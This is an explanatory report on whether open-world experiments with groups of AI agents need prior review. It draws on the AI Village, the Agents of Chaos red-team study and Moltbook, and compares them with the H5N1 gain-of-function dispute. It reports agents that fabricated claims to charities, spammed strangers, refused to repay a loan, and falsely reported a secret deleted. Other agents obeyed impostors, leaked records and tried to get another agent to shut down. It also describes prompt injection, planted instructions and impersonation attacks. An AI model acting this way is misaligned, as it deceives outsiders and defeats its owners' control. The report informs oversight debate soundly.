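# Should open-world experiments on groups of AI agents need safety review before they start?

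## AI agent collectives, open-world experiments and prior review

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Since 2025, researchers, companies and hobbyists have run groups of agents on the live internet, where the agents can email strangers, spend money and influence one another. It is not settled whether someone other than the experimenter should have to judge these experiments safe before they begin, or who that should be.

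The question arises now because open-world experiments have become common and fairly cheap. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the experiments spread within about a year across AI companies, universities, non-profits and independent groups, at reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Some have also grown. The AI Village, a public project in which agents pursue shared goals, has gone from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

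Ordinary businesses have been more careful. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of firms. They found that few of the firms connect agents to one another by design, and that agents dealing with customers mostly do narrow jobs under strict limits. A private individual has no compliance department and can approve a project alone. So if the public does encounter large groups of loosely supervised agents, an experiment is a likely place for that to happen first.

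### What an AI agent can do

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between requests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls it a ["stateless inference engine"](#) and treats the agent as the model together with the prompts, memory, tools and control software around it.

The formal definition in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also allows all of these parts to change over time, so an agent may come to differ from the version its designers tested. Reid and colleagues describe the loop as three repeating steps: the model plans, the surrounding software carries out the chosen action, and the result returns to the model as new input.

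Tools are the software through which the model's output changes something. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives fetching a web page and clicking a button as examples. These carry very different risks, since a click can buy, publish or delete something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, includes only systems that have write access to a computer and can choose their own tools.

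An AI agent's memory is often a file. Kozobarich explains that an agent in the AI Village takes 40 actions and then selects what to keep in the file, which is included in the prompt for its next session. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it. Work can continue for weeks this way, but the summaries lose doubts sooner than conclusions, and the agent later treats the conclusions as settled fact.

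An agent that wakes on a schedule does not need a person to start each round of work. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default to check for changes. With tools, memory and a schedule, an agent can keep sending emails or buying things while its operator (the person or organisation that set it up and can stop it) is asleep. The model provider, which supplies the underlying language model, is often a separate company from the operator.

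### What changes when agents interact

An agent collective is a set of agents that can affect one another through messages, shared files, markets or a common platform. An operator can run a hundred copies of one design, each with its own memory and task, and any flaw in the design will be present in every copy. Human employees tend to make different mistakes, and Reid and colleagues see no parallel in a human workforce for such correlated failures.

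Groups of AI agents are attractive because they can divide up work. At the software company Cursor, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in a week, though Kapoor and colleagues note that the swarm had shrunk to two or three effective agents before it was reorganised into a hierarchy. When agents delegate work, an agent may also get its instructions from another agent, several steps removed from the human who wanted the work done.

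Mistakes spread through the same channels. When one agent's output becomes the next one's input, a false statement looks like any other information. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models this as a random process. It splits each response into single claims, checks them, and tracks whether errors grow, fade or get corrected as they pass down a chain of agents. Group pressure can make this worse. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which agents received persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts from other agents, and afterwards kept the falsehoods as memories. Requests can spread too, because a message from another agent reaches the model as text, much as the operator's instructions do.

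Testing each agent separately does not settle how the group will behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, all of which take at least two parties. This supports assessing the collective as a whole. But if the designers cannot predict the group's behavior from its members, a committee reading the design will struggle to predict it too.

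### What counts as an open-world experiment

Kapoor and colleagues were trying to measure what agents can do, and had grown dissatisfied with benchmarks, the fixed sets of automatically graded tasks that dominate the field. They give five dimensions for recognising an open-world evaluation:

- **Openness:** whether it takes place among live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks.
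- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough to inspect closely.
- **Human intervention:** whether people may help when the agent hits an obstacle that has nothing to do with the skill under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** whether the findings rest mainly on close reading of the agent's logs.

No single dimension determines whether an experiment counts as open-world. A project in which agents wrote a C compiler qualifies despite its closed environment, because it was long, one-off and closely studied.

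That makes sense for measurement but less for safety. Only openness directly affects where harm can occur; the other four mostly affect what the researcher can learn. A safety reviewer also needs to ask whether the agents interact and whether the experiment exposes outsiders, meaning people or organisations that never agreed to it. For review purposes, then, an open-world experiment is a study in which agents act on live systems and can reach outsiders. A sealed experiment, such as the compiler project, is one whose designers mean to keep the agents away from both.

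The App Store test by Kapoor and colleagues, the first in a series called CRUX, shows how little it takes to run an open-world experiment. They asked one agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it published, and gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Approval took ten days. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Most of the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had responded.

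People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it already had. The agent's second error, found later in the logs, was to invent a phone number when Apple's form required one. The team may have encouraged this by telling the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help.

This was an open-world experiment because Apple's reviewers spent time on the app and received a false phone number without agreeing to take part. The harm was trivial, and the team had kept its two rehearsals out of Apple's queue to avoid burdening it. The experiment only marginally involved a collective. The main agent handed some of its status checks to helper agents, but they all worked for one operator on one task.

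A collective of thousands of agents proving theorems is far larger, but the case for this kind of review is weaker. According to OpenAI figures quoted on Simon Willison's personal weblog, agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sent 2.7 million messages and reached their answer about 88 hours after the first agent started. If agents in such a run can reach only one another and a proof checker, the experiment is sealed off from the outside world, whatever its size. The case for review is weaker only if that restriction holds, so a reviewer would want to see how the operator enforces it.

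An experiment in a community of volunteers is harder to classify. In June 2026 the event organiser Edge City and the Cosmos Institute offered personal agents to people attending a month-long temporary village in Northern California. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports 239 agents, which could read the village calendar, accept invitations for their owners, and negotiate with other agents over whom their owners should meet. The agents held 11,593 negotiations, and those that produced a match took a median of 4.9 seconds. The median time from the discovery of a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours. In the end, 147 introductions led to conversations.

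Residents created AI personas that used a separate tool to divide $10,000 of community money among proposals that included 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a trauma-imaging study. The residents did not confirm the final allocation before it went on the public ledger.

Hundreds of people attend the village, and claiming an agent was optional, so the experiment could affect people who had not opted in. Someone without an agent could still be approached by a stranger on an agent's advice, and had a stake in how the common fund was spent. Consent was also incomplete among the owners. They had all chosen to set up an agent, but agreeing to have an assistant is not the same as agreeing that it may attribute invented ideas to you, as some of these agents did. The village narrowly meets the definition, and the exposure was mild.

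The experiment would also have been hard to review in advance. Residents taught their agents to use new tools, connected outside services and built forums and games for them, so by the end of the month the experiment was noticeably different from the one a reviewer would have approved on the first day. Together, the agents also used up the shared supply of model credits, a failure that a reviewer would miss by checking only whether each agent served its owner well.

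Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that humans may only watch, involves plenty of interaction and public exposure, but its launch in January 2026 was not part of a study. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) describes a new platform that was widely discussed online, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports its sale soon afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues count a deployment as an evaluation only when someone documents the agents' role systematically and publicly. Under a similar test, the launch of Moltbook would not count as an experiment, but a researcher's release of agents onto it to see what happens would. This is awkward because the same agents could do the same things to the same people in both cases, and only the documentation would differ. A rule that covered only experiments would also give companies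 a reason to call their experiments products.

A sealed test that leaks is still a sealed experiment by design, but it can affect people outside it. A reviewer can classify only the plan, so it is useful to ask what the agents in any supposedly sealed test could reach if the seal failed. That may include places no designer thought of. Lacsina, in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, reports researchers' finding that thousands of agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board. An operator who discovers a leak and continues the test is running an open-world experiment from that moment.

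### What prior review is

Prior review is an assessment that an experiment must pass before it starts, carried out by someone other than the experimenter. The reviewer could be a university committee, a model provider or a government agency, but must have the power to refuse. The Cosmos Institute's account of the village mentions no ethics review. Apple examined the CRUX app in advance and could have rejected it, but it was judging a product, not whether the experiment should go ahead. The app passed with an invented phone number and a sound switch that did nothing.

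Notification is a less demanding requirement, under which the experimenter tells an authority, a platform or a model provider what is about to happen and may then proceed. The CRUX team could have notified Apple before submitting the app, but that might have spoiled the test by putting the reviewers on their guard.

The team disclosed its results to Apple's product security staff four weeks before publishing them, but after Apple had already accepted the app. It wanted to warn Apple about spam. Setting up the agent had taken roughly eight hours of human work and $50, and a spammer would need to do this only once to submit thousands of apps. Such a warning can protect people from the next user of a technique, but it comes too late for anyone the experiment itself has affected.

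During the run, the CRUX team checked on its agent once a day, which was often enough to catch a stalled process but not the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues now recommend adding an automated watchdog that flags anomalies as they occur. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act on the conditions that lead to a failure, from recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit its consequences. Monitoring is mainly a recovery control. In a prior review, a reviewer checks that both kinds of control exist and are strong enough for the experiment, and can make live monitoring a condition of approval.

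Liability holds someone accountable for harm after it happens. It cannot deter the agent, which has no job or savings to lose, so it depends on finding a person or organisation responsible for the agent. Unlike prior review, it lets the experimenter decide whether to start.

Open-world experiments on groups of AI agents are usually compared to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property and becomes controversial when it could make a pathogen more dangerous. In both fields, researchers may create a hazard to study it, and outsiders may be harmed if it escapes. The US government has spent more than a decade trying to decide which gain-of-function experiments need approval before they start.

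## What open experiments have found and whom they have harmed

Whether open-world experiments need controls like those governments have placed on pathogen research depends partly on what those experiments have done so far. Three cases have detailed public records: the AI Village, a two-week university study called *Agents of Chaos*, and Moltbook. Moltbook was a product, but it brought together far more agents than the other two, and outside researchers have studied it.

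### The AI Village

Sage, an American non-profit, started the AI Village on 1 April 2025 and told its first agents to raise as much money for charity as they could. Each agent has its own Linux computer, full internet access, a Google Workspace account with Gmail, and a group chat with the others. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the operators' review of the year by Tekofsky, reports that Sage set 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each and tried 19 models during 2025. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that by August 2026 Sage was also running a side village of 11 agents that was open to humans.

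Sage wanted to see what agents do when they have a vague goal or get stuck. While members of the public advised them in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 and drew 23 people to a park to hear a story the agents had written. After Sage closed the chat to humans, the agents made $200 selling merchandise, gained 98 newsletter subscribers, and recruited 39 people for an experiment that had no control condition. During recruitment, Sage had to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

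Sage repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with more capable agents, and they raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, because viewers had been the main donors the first time. The sum is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents had become better fundraisers.

The shared chat had mixed effects. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. But in a contest to win as many computer games as possible, agents took up the games their rivals were beating and scored higher totals. When Sage reran the contest without the chat, each agent kept playing the first game it picked. Sage has also given a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. Tekofsky warns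 against generalising from these results, since each model has only one instance with one accumulated memory.

#### The emails of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One built a web tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits. Sage then asked the agents to create a popular daily puzzle game. Four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models promoted both products by email, and within two weeks they had tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most of the messages contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person.

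Tekofsky traces how one of the false claims developed. Two representatives of Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, had replied to the agents and turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew into one that Heifer had adopted the tool and was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly read the rejection it received, and its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's version, but it used Sonnet's version in its emails.

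Interaction between the agents supplied one falsehood and made it more believable, but several of the models tended to make things up without any help. Nobody had circulated a false claim about the puzzle game, yet most of the Claude agents began inventing things about it after five to ten emails, including testimonials from teachers and user numbers. GPT-5 sent only seven emails and also made up endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones.

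It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. In November 2025, Tekofsky had found no case in which an agent wrote down an intention to lie and then lied. Sage later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and did so. Such cases were rare, and most of the false emails were not among them, but the charities received false information whether or not it was deliberate.

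#### Acts of kindness

Sage published its account of these emails on 21 November 2025 but did not yet tell the agents to stop writing to strangers. At Christmas it asked them to do random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 began thanking well-known programmers. It found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the records of a public code project and sent him a six-paragraph thank-you message. It had written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other designers of programming languages, in the previous half hour.

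Pike wrote on Bluesky that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry, and Gizmodo and other outlets covered his complaint. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, pieced together what had happened from the transcripts that Sage makes public. Willison objected that Sage let the agents send unsolicited email to real people without a human looking at it first, which took up the time of people who had nothing to do with the experiment. Willison expected agents to make mistakes and did not object to the mistakes themselves. Willison also disliked the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", which had led some readers to blame Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied the model and did not run the experiment.

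Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really worked out how to handle it. Sage had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith thought the wasted time was minimal, but conceded that Sage should probably have made the change during the poverty goal and that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected.

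This is fairly good evidence for some outside check. The operators meant well and had published a description of the same problem a month earlier, but they still misjudged how recipients would feel. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by asking who might receive unsolicited email. The timing of the review would have mattered, though, because in April 2025 a reviewer would have seen four agents that needed constant help to use a computer, and might reasonably have decided that email was a minor concern.

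It is also unclear what the reviewer should have demanded. Some instruction in the prompt was necessary even if Sage disabled the agents' accounts, because an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere. Willison at first thought that such an instruction was a weak remedy and that Sage should disable the accounts.

Sage later went further. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that by June 2026 an agent had to submit the recipient and content of any message to a new person, and staff approved it only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. The team had noticed that agents often overestimated how much people would want to hear from them, or did not consider this at all. This requirement is close to what Willison had asked for, although the people giving approval also run the experiment.

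Agents do not need permission to answer someone who wrote first, or to contact AIs outside the Village. The second exemption has risks because even sites for agents have people who run them and pay for their servers. In 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, an agent blogging platform with 37 writers, and posted 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments.

#### A loan that an agent would not repay

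Two months after Binksmith described the approval system, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 got into a dispute with a group of outsiders on Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The agent borrowed about 5,000 units of the site's currency from a stranger, bet it on tennis, and refused to pay it back. Sage's post on the dispute is listed on AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page. floomf2653, a viewer who followed the recordings, gives a detailed timeline in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*.

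On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 realised that it had imagined the tournament victories behind its bet, and considered selling at a loss to meet the deadline. Two hours later someone broke into its account and sent most of the money away. GLM-5.2, another agent in the Village, whose job was to look after the agents' well-being, began to describe the lender and others asking for repayment as a coordinated "pressure campaign". Opus 4.6 then changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. The next day it said it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount.

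In floomf2653's view, the refusal would not have happened without GLM-5.2. The timing and the edit to the memory file are consistent with that. But Opus 4.6 also gave a simpler reason: paying would wreck its balance and contradict its goal. An agent told to make money might have reached that conclusion alone, and nobody has rerun the episode without GLM-5.2. The lender lost only play money, but an agent trading with real money could treat a creditor the same way.

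### Agents of Chaos

The AI Village's operators mostly watched their agents, but for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira, ran day and night on virtual machines, simulated computers kept apart from anyone's personal files. They had email accounts and access to Discord, a group-chat service. They could also run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

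The team used OpenClaw without following its security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people communicate directly with an agent. The findings therefore apply to a loosely secured system. The team did not try to estimate how often each failure would occur, though a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

Most of the eleven case studies involve one agent obeying the wrong person. An agent named Ash gave 124 email records to a researcher who was not its owner. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number but supplied the full text of the email containing it when the researcher asked for that email. In a separate case, Ash wiped its mail program to protect a secret and reported success, although the email containing the secret was still on the mail provider's server.

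Some failures needed more than one agent. In one test, a researcher told Ash and Flux each to respond whenever the other posted. They talked for about an hour before stopping on their own. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a background task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The idea for the test came from a false alarm, when the agents' owner saw an apparently endless conversation, panicked and shut Flux down. The owner had been watching closely but only later learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

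The other case began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of community rules and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added instructions disguised as holidays and lists of banned members. Ash refused about half the time, but always complied once the researcher had reworded the instruction enough times. It removed people from the Discord server and emailed Flux to try to manipulate it into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route into that agent too. Testing Ash alone could have shown that it would follow the planted instructions, but not that it would share the link with another agent.

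#### The attacks that failed

The researchers also describe five cases in which the agents did better than expected. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents by hiding the instructions in encoded text, in an image and in fake system commands. The agent recognised the attempts and kept refusing, even after more than 14 variations of one approach. The agent Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email. The agent Jarvis refused to alter stored messages directly, even though it had just handed over their contents.

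In two of these cases the agents helped each other. Doug and Mira both received an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They correctly agreed that it was a trick, but they confirmed this by asking the Discord account that the email had called compromised, so their agreement made them more confident without giving them any more evidence. On another occasion Doug refused a request to move a file, learned that Mira had complied, and warned Mira about the person asking. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no trace of this decision in its memory files, so it may not have lasted.

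Shapira and colleagues do not treat the failed attacks as proof of safety. Several people had tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them succeeded in a new private channel, where Ash could not see its earlier suspicions. The team also left some failed attempts out of its records, so no one can calculate a success rate.

#### Effects outside the laboratory

The experiment did little harm to outsiders, largely because of its design. The bank details and Social Security number belonged to an invented person, and most of the people the agents dealt with were researchers who had chosen to take part. The worst material loss was the owner's mail setup, which had taken a long time to install.

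The agents could still use email and Moltbook. Ash published a document on Moltbook that named six members of the laboratory without their consent. After the two weeks, a researcher impersonating Ash's owner told it that a man called Haman Harasha was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its entire contact list and other people. Only an unrelated suspension from Moltbook kept it from posting the warning there too. Haman Harasha is the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, so no living person's reputation was at stake, but if the researcher had used a real person's name, the warning would have been libel.

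Most of the changes the team describes are repairs. The owner reinstalled the mail software. The team upgraded OpenClaw after scheduled tasks kept failing, and limited Ash to answering unread messages after Ash repeatedly replied to the same ones. To address impersonation, Shapira and colleagues suggest giving each agent its owner's permanent Discord ID, but note that many other services have no equivalent.

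### Moltbook

Moltbook gave its agents no common task. Owners take part through agents, often running on OpenClaw, and what each agent can do depends on its owner. By default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can reach all the files and passwords stored there, so a malicious post that fools the agent can expose them.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied a public archive of the site from 28 January to 5 February. It contained 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Shapira and colleagues mention a larger figure of 2.6 million registered agents in the first weeks, and the platform at one point claimed 1.5 million.

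The security company Wiz could check that claim because Moltbook had left its database open to the internet. The records contained roughly 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 claimed agents for each person. They also included email addresses and the keys that control agents' accounts, so an intruder could have posted under an agent's name. Moltbook secured the database after Wiz reported the problem. This was an ordinary security failure by a company, and a review of only the agents' behavior would have missed it.

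#### Attacks and scams

Zhang and colleagues used software that searches for suspicious patterns and found 15,915 attempted attacks. Of these, 61.5 percent were attempts to misuse software interfaces and 31.9 percent were social engineering, which works by persuasion. Another 3.7 percent were prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read.

Zhang and colleagues argue that social engineering was the most effective attack and that the platform rewarded it. Posts containing attacks had an average score of 309, against 51 for other posts, and the four highest-scoring posts all used social engineering. These averages are weak evidence. The four posts have a combined score of nearly 2.8 million, more than half the total for all attack posts. The top one has about 730,000 upvotes, although the archive includes only 27,269 agents. Another post contained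 working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system, so some of the scores may well be fake. Attack posts also drew about twice as many comments as other posts, a smaller difference that is probably closer to the truth.

Replies to the attacks are more informative. Agents discussed the content as philosophy in about 17 percent of replies, warned about it or reported it in 7.5 percent, and went along with it in 4.9 percent. That last rate is low but still high enough to matter on a large platform. A reply that agrees with an attacker does not prove that the agent acted on it.

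Some of the activity was plainly meant to make money. One operation used 136 agent names to post the same message 2,411 times, and each post was meant to create units of a cryptocurrency called CLAW. Clark (2026) found cryptocurrency scams among the big posts on 1 February in *Import AI 443*. The archive also contained 572 strings that looked like API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. Zhang and colleagues count messages rather than losses, so it is unclear how many people the scams cheated or how many of the keys worked.

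#### Did the agents form a society?

Moltbook attracted attention mainly because its agents seemed to be building a society. Within days the site had posts about government, trade and a religion called Crustafarianism, which had a lobster god and five tenets. Zhang and colleagues describe these as institutions that arose spontaneously, but their method for detecting them was to count keywords. Crustafarianism had 153 posts and 51 subscribers.

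The agents did not interact much like a society. Among the 148,273 pairs in which one agent had replied to the other, only 4.1 percent had replied in both directions. Nearly nine in ten comments responded to the original post rather than to another comment, and no thread went more than four levels deep. Almost half of the communities went silent within an hour of being created. The study concludes that the sociality was largely an illusion.

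Human influence is another problem. Activity rose during American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners were directing their agents. About 13.7 percent of the agents showed signs of sharing an owner with other agents, such as numbered names or duplicate posts. Wiz's finding also suggests human influence.

Observers can call behavior emergent only if they know that nobody asked for it, and on Moltbook they can't see the owners' instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes looking at causes and effects instead. If an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency website, observers could check whether it is really working on one and whether it avoids such work when it next has a choice. They can't check this from an archive of posts alone. Sage records its agents' reasoning and memories as well as their messages, which is why Tekofsky could follow the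 Heifer rumour from one agent to the next. These detailed records of eleven agents were more useful for supporting claims about how agents influence one another than posts from 27,269 anonymous agents.

Meta bought Moltbook, which had started with an open database and no reliable count of its users.

### Which findings needed live outsiders

The documented harm in these three cases was mostly nuisance, exposed data and fraud. The nuisance is the best documented, because Sage publishes its transcripts and some recipients complained. Most of the evidence of fraud is of attempts. None of the published accounts describes a physical injury or a large financial loss, but people who were cheated on Moltbook had no obvious place to report it.

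Many of the experiments' findings did not depend on these outsiders. The false contact list spread entirely within the AI Village. Sage could have discovered that its agents lie in promotional emails by delivering the messages to a dummy inbox, and a researcher could have written the rejection that Heifer sent. The twenty people who attacked the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were volunteers, so the team could have blocked outgoing email and Moltbook and still obtained nearly all of its results. The loop between Ash and Flux needed only a private server, as did the spread of the altered rules.

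Other findings did depend on people who had not signed up. Sage misjudged how recipients would react to a thank-you note, and its staff would probably have made the same mistake if they had played the recipients. The second fundraiser failed because real donors lost interest. Strangers on Manifold lent an agent money, broke into its account and then argued with it for days, and few designers would have thought to script all three. Moltbook attracted scammers because there was something to steal. These findings were all about how people respond to agents, and some could still have come from volunteers who agreed in advance to take part without knowing what would happen.

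Connecting agents to the open internet may not convince them that their situation is real. The usual reason for doing so is that agents may act differently if they know they are in a test. But by late 2025, agents in the AI Village often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. On 31 December, Gemini 3 Pro noted that it was day 274 "in this simulation", although it was connected to the live internet and had a working email account.

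## The bird flu experiments and the 2014 funding pause

American rules for reviewing risky pathogen research grew out of a dispute about bird flu. In the early 2000s, a growing number of people caught the H5N1 strain from birds. An estimated 60 percent of them died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). But the virus did not spread easily between people.

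Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to spread through the air among mammals. In 2011 their teams modified viruses derived from it and tested them in ferrets, which are the usual substitute for people in studies of how flu spreads. Both teams found that a small number of mutations let the viruses spread through the air between ferrets.

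Nobody had known whether H5N1 could do this, so the result was a useful warning about a natural threat. But two laboratories now held flu viruses with a new ability to spread between mammals, and two journals had papers explaining how to make them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had helped pay for both studies.

### The fight over publication

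Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts on research that people could misuse, to examine both. In December 2011 the Board advised the journals to leave out details that would help someone reproduce the viruses. The Board was worried about bioterrorism, but *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the Board also feared more laboratories would take up the work, making an accident more likely.

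*Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, called the advice unprecedented, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. The journals were willing to omit the details if the government found a way to give them to scientists who needed them. No such system existed, and NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) reports that the Board ran into legal and logistical barriers.

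The Board reconsidered in March 2012, after the authors had revised their papers and presented more data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term. They also thought the findings could improve surveillance of wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with other countries on pandemic preparedness.

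The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could enable misuse fairly soon. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. In April the NIH director and the health secretary sided with the majority, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reports. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

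The Board entered the dispute too late to do much about accidents. The teams had already made the viruses, so its members mainly argued about who should read the details. They recognised this problem and called for oversight to begin early in a project, well before anyone has a manuscript. They also noted that no specific guidelines existed for deciding whether future flu experiments of this kind should go ahead.

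### The researchers' own moratorium

On 20 January 2012, with both papers still unpublished, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss it. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News, 2012) describes an interview in which Fouchier acknowledged that they were also concerned about a government move to stop the research.

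The halt lasted a year. The WHO meeting recommended continuing it until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists with their own government's approval should resume work, since it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. The countries that had decided disagreed on containment. Canada required its highest level for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while a Dutch advisory commission considered the level below it sufficient when combined with the extra precautions at Fouchier's laboratory.

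Forty researchers declared the moratorium over on 23 January 2013. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (CIDRAP News, 2013) quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, who called this "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that such an analysis was still missing, but credited the moratorium with closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of the safety measures.

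The researchers' pause lasted about six times as long as they had promised, which is fairly good evidence that a small research community can stop work voluntarily. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when to resume, and they resumed without the independent analysis their critics wanted.

The US government could delay only the experiments it was funding. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks with non-NIH money, while Kawaoka had to wait for new US funding guidelines, which the health department issued that February.

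### How laboratory accidents led to the pause

The argument revived in May 2014, when Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Alison Galvani published *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They used the ferret studies as examples of research that creates potential pandemic pathogens, which they defined as new infectious agents that can probably spread efficiently among people, cause serious disease and face little existing immunity.

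That summer, officials discovered a series of safety failures at federal laboratories. CIDRAP News' *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* mentions lapses involving anthrax and H5N1 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and smallpox samples found in a Food and Drug Administration facility. The CDC also regulated security at some other laboratories. Shea (2014) reports in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* that the agency's director said the failures might reflect carelessness among scientists who handle pathogens regularly.

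The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) points out that none of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments. The incidents mattered because the flu researchers had assured the public that trained staff in secure laboratories would minimise the risk of a release, and trained staff at some of the country's leading laboratories had now been shown to lose track of smallpox.

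On 14 July a group of scientists that included Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, published a joint statement as the Cambridge Working Group (2014). They warned that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American academic and government laboratories. They wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer approaches, according to the text reprinted on the blog Avian Flu Diary (2014).

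The accident figure covers all regulated pathogens, and the incidents vary widely in severity. It is good evidence that laboratories make mistakes, but it can't show how often a laboratory would release a modified flu virus.

In the same week, NIH dismissed the Board's 11 remaining original members by email. One of them, Michael Imperiale, called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory", according to Avian Flu Diary. They were among those who had spent the winter of 2011 on the ferret papers, and the government was about to ask the Board for advice on the same subject.

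A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose supporters included Kawaoka, soon replied that researchers needed to study dangerous pathogens and could do so safely. The group added that the results of such research are often unanticipated and accumulate over time, which makes risk-benefit analysis difficult. That is true of much basic science, but it could be said in defence of almost any experiment, so it gives reviewers little help in telling valuable experiments from reckless ones.

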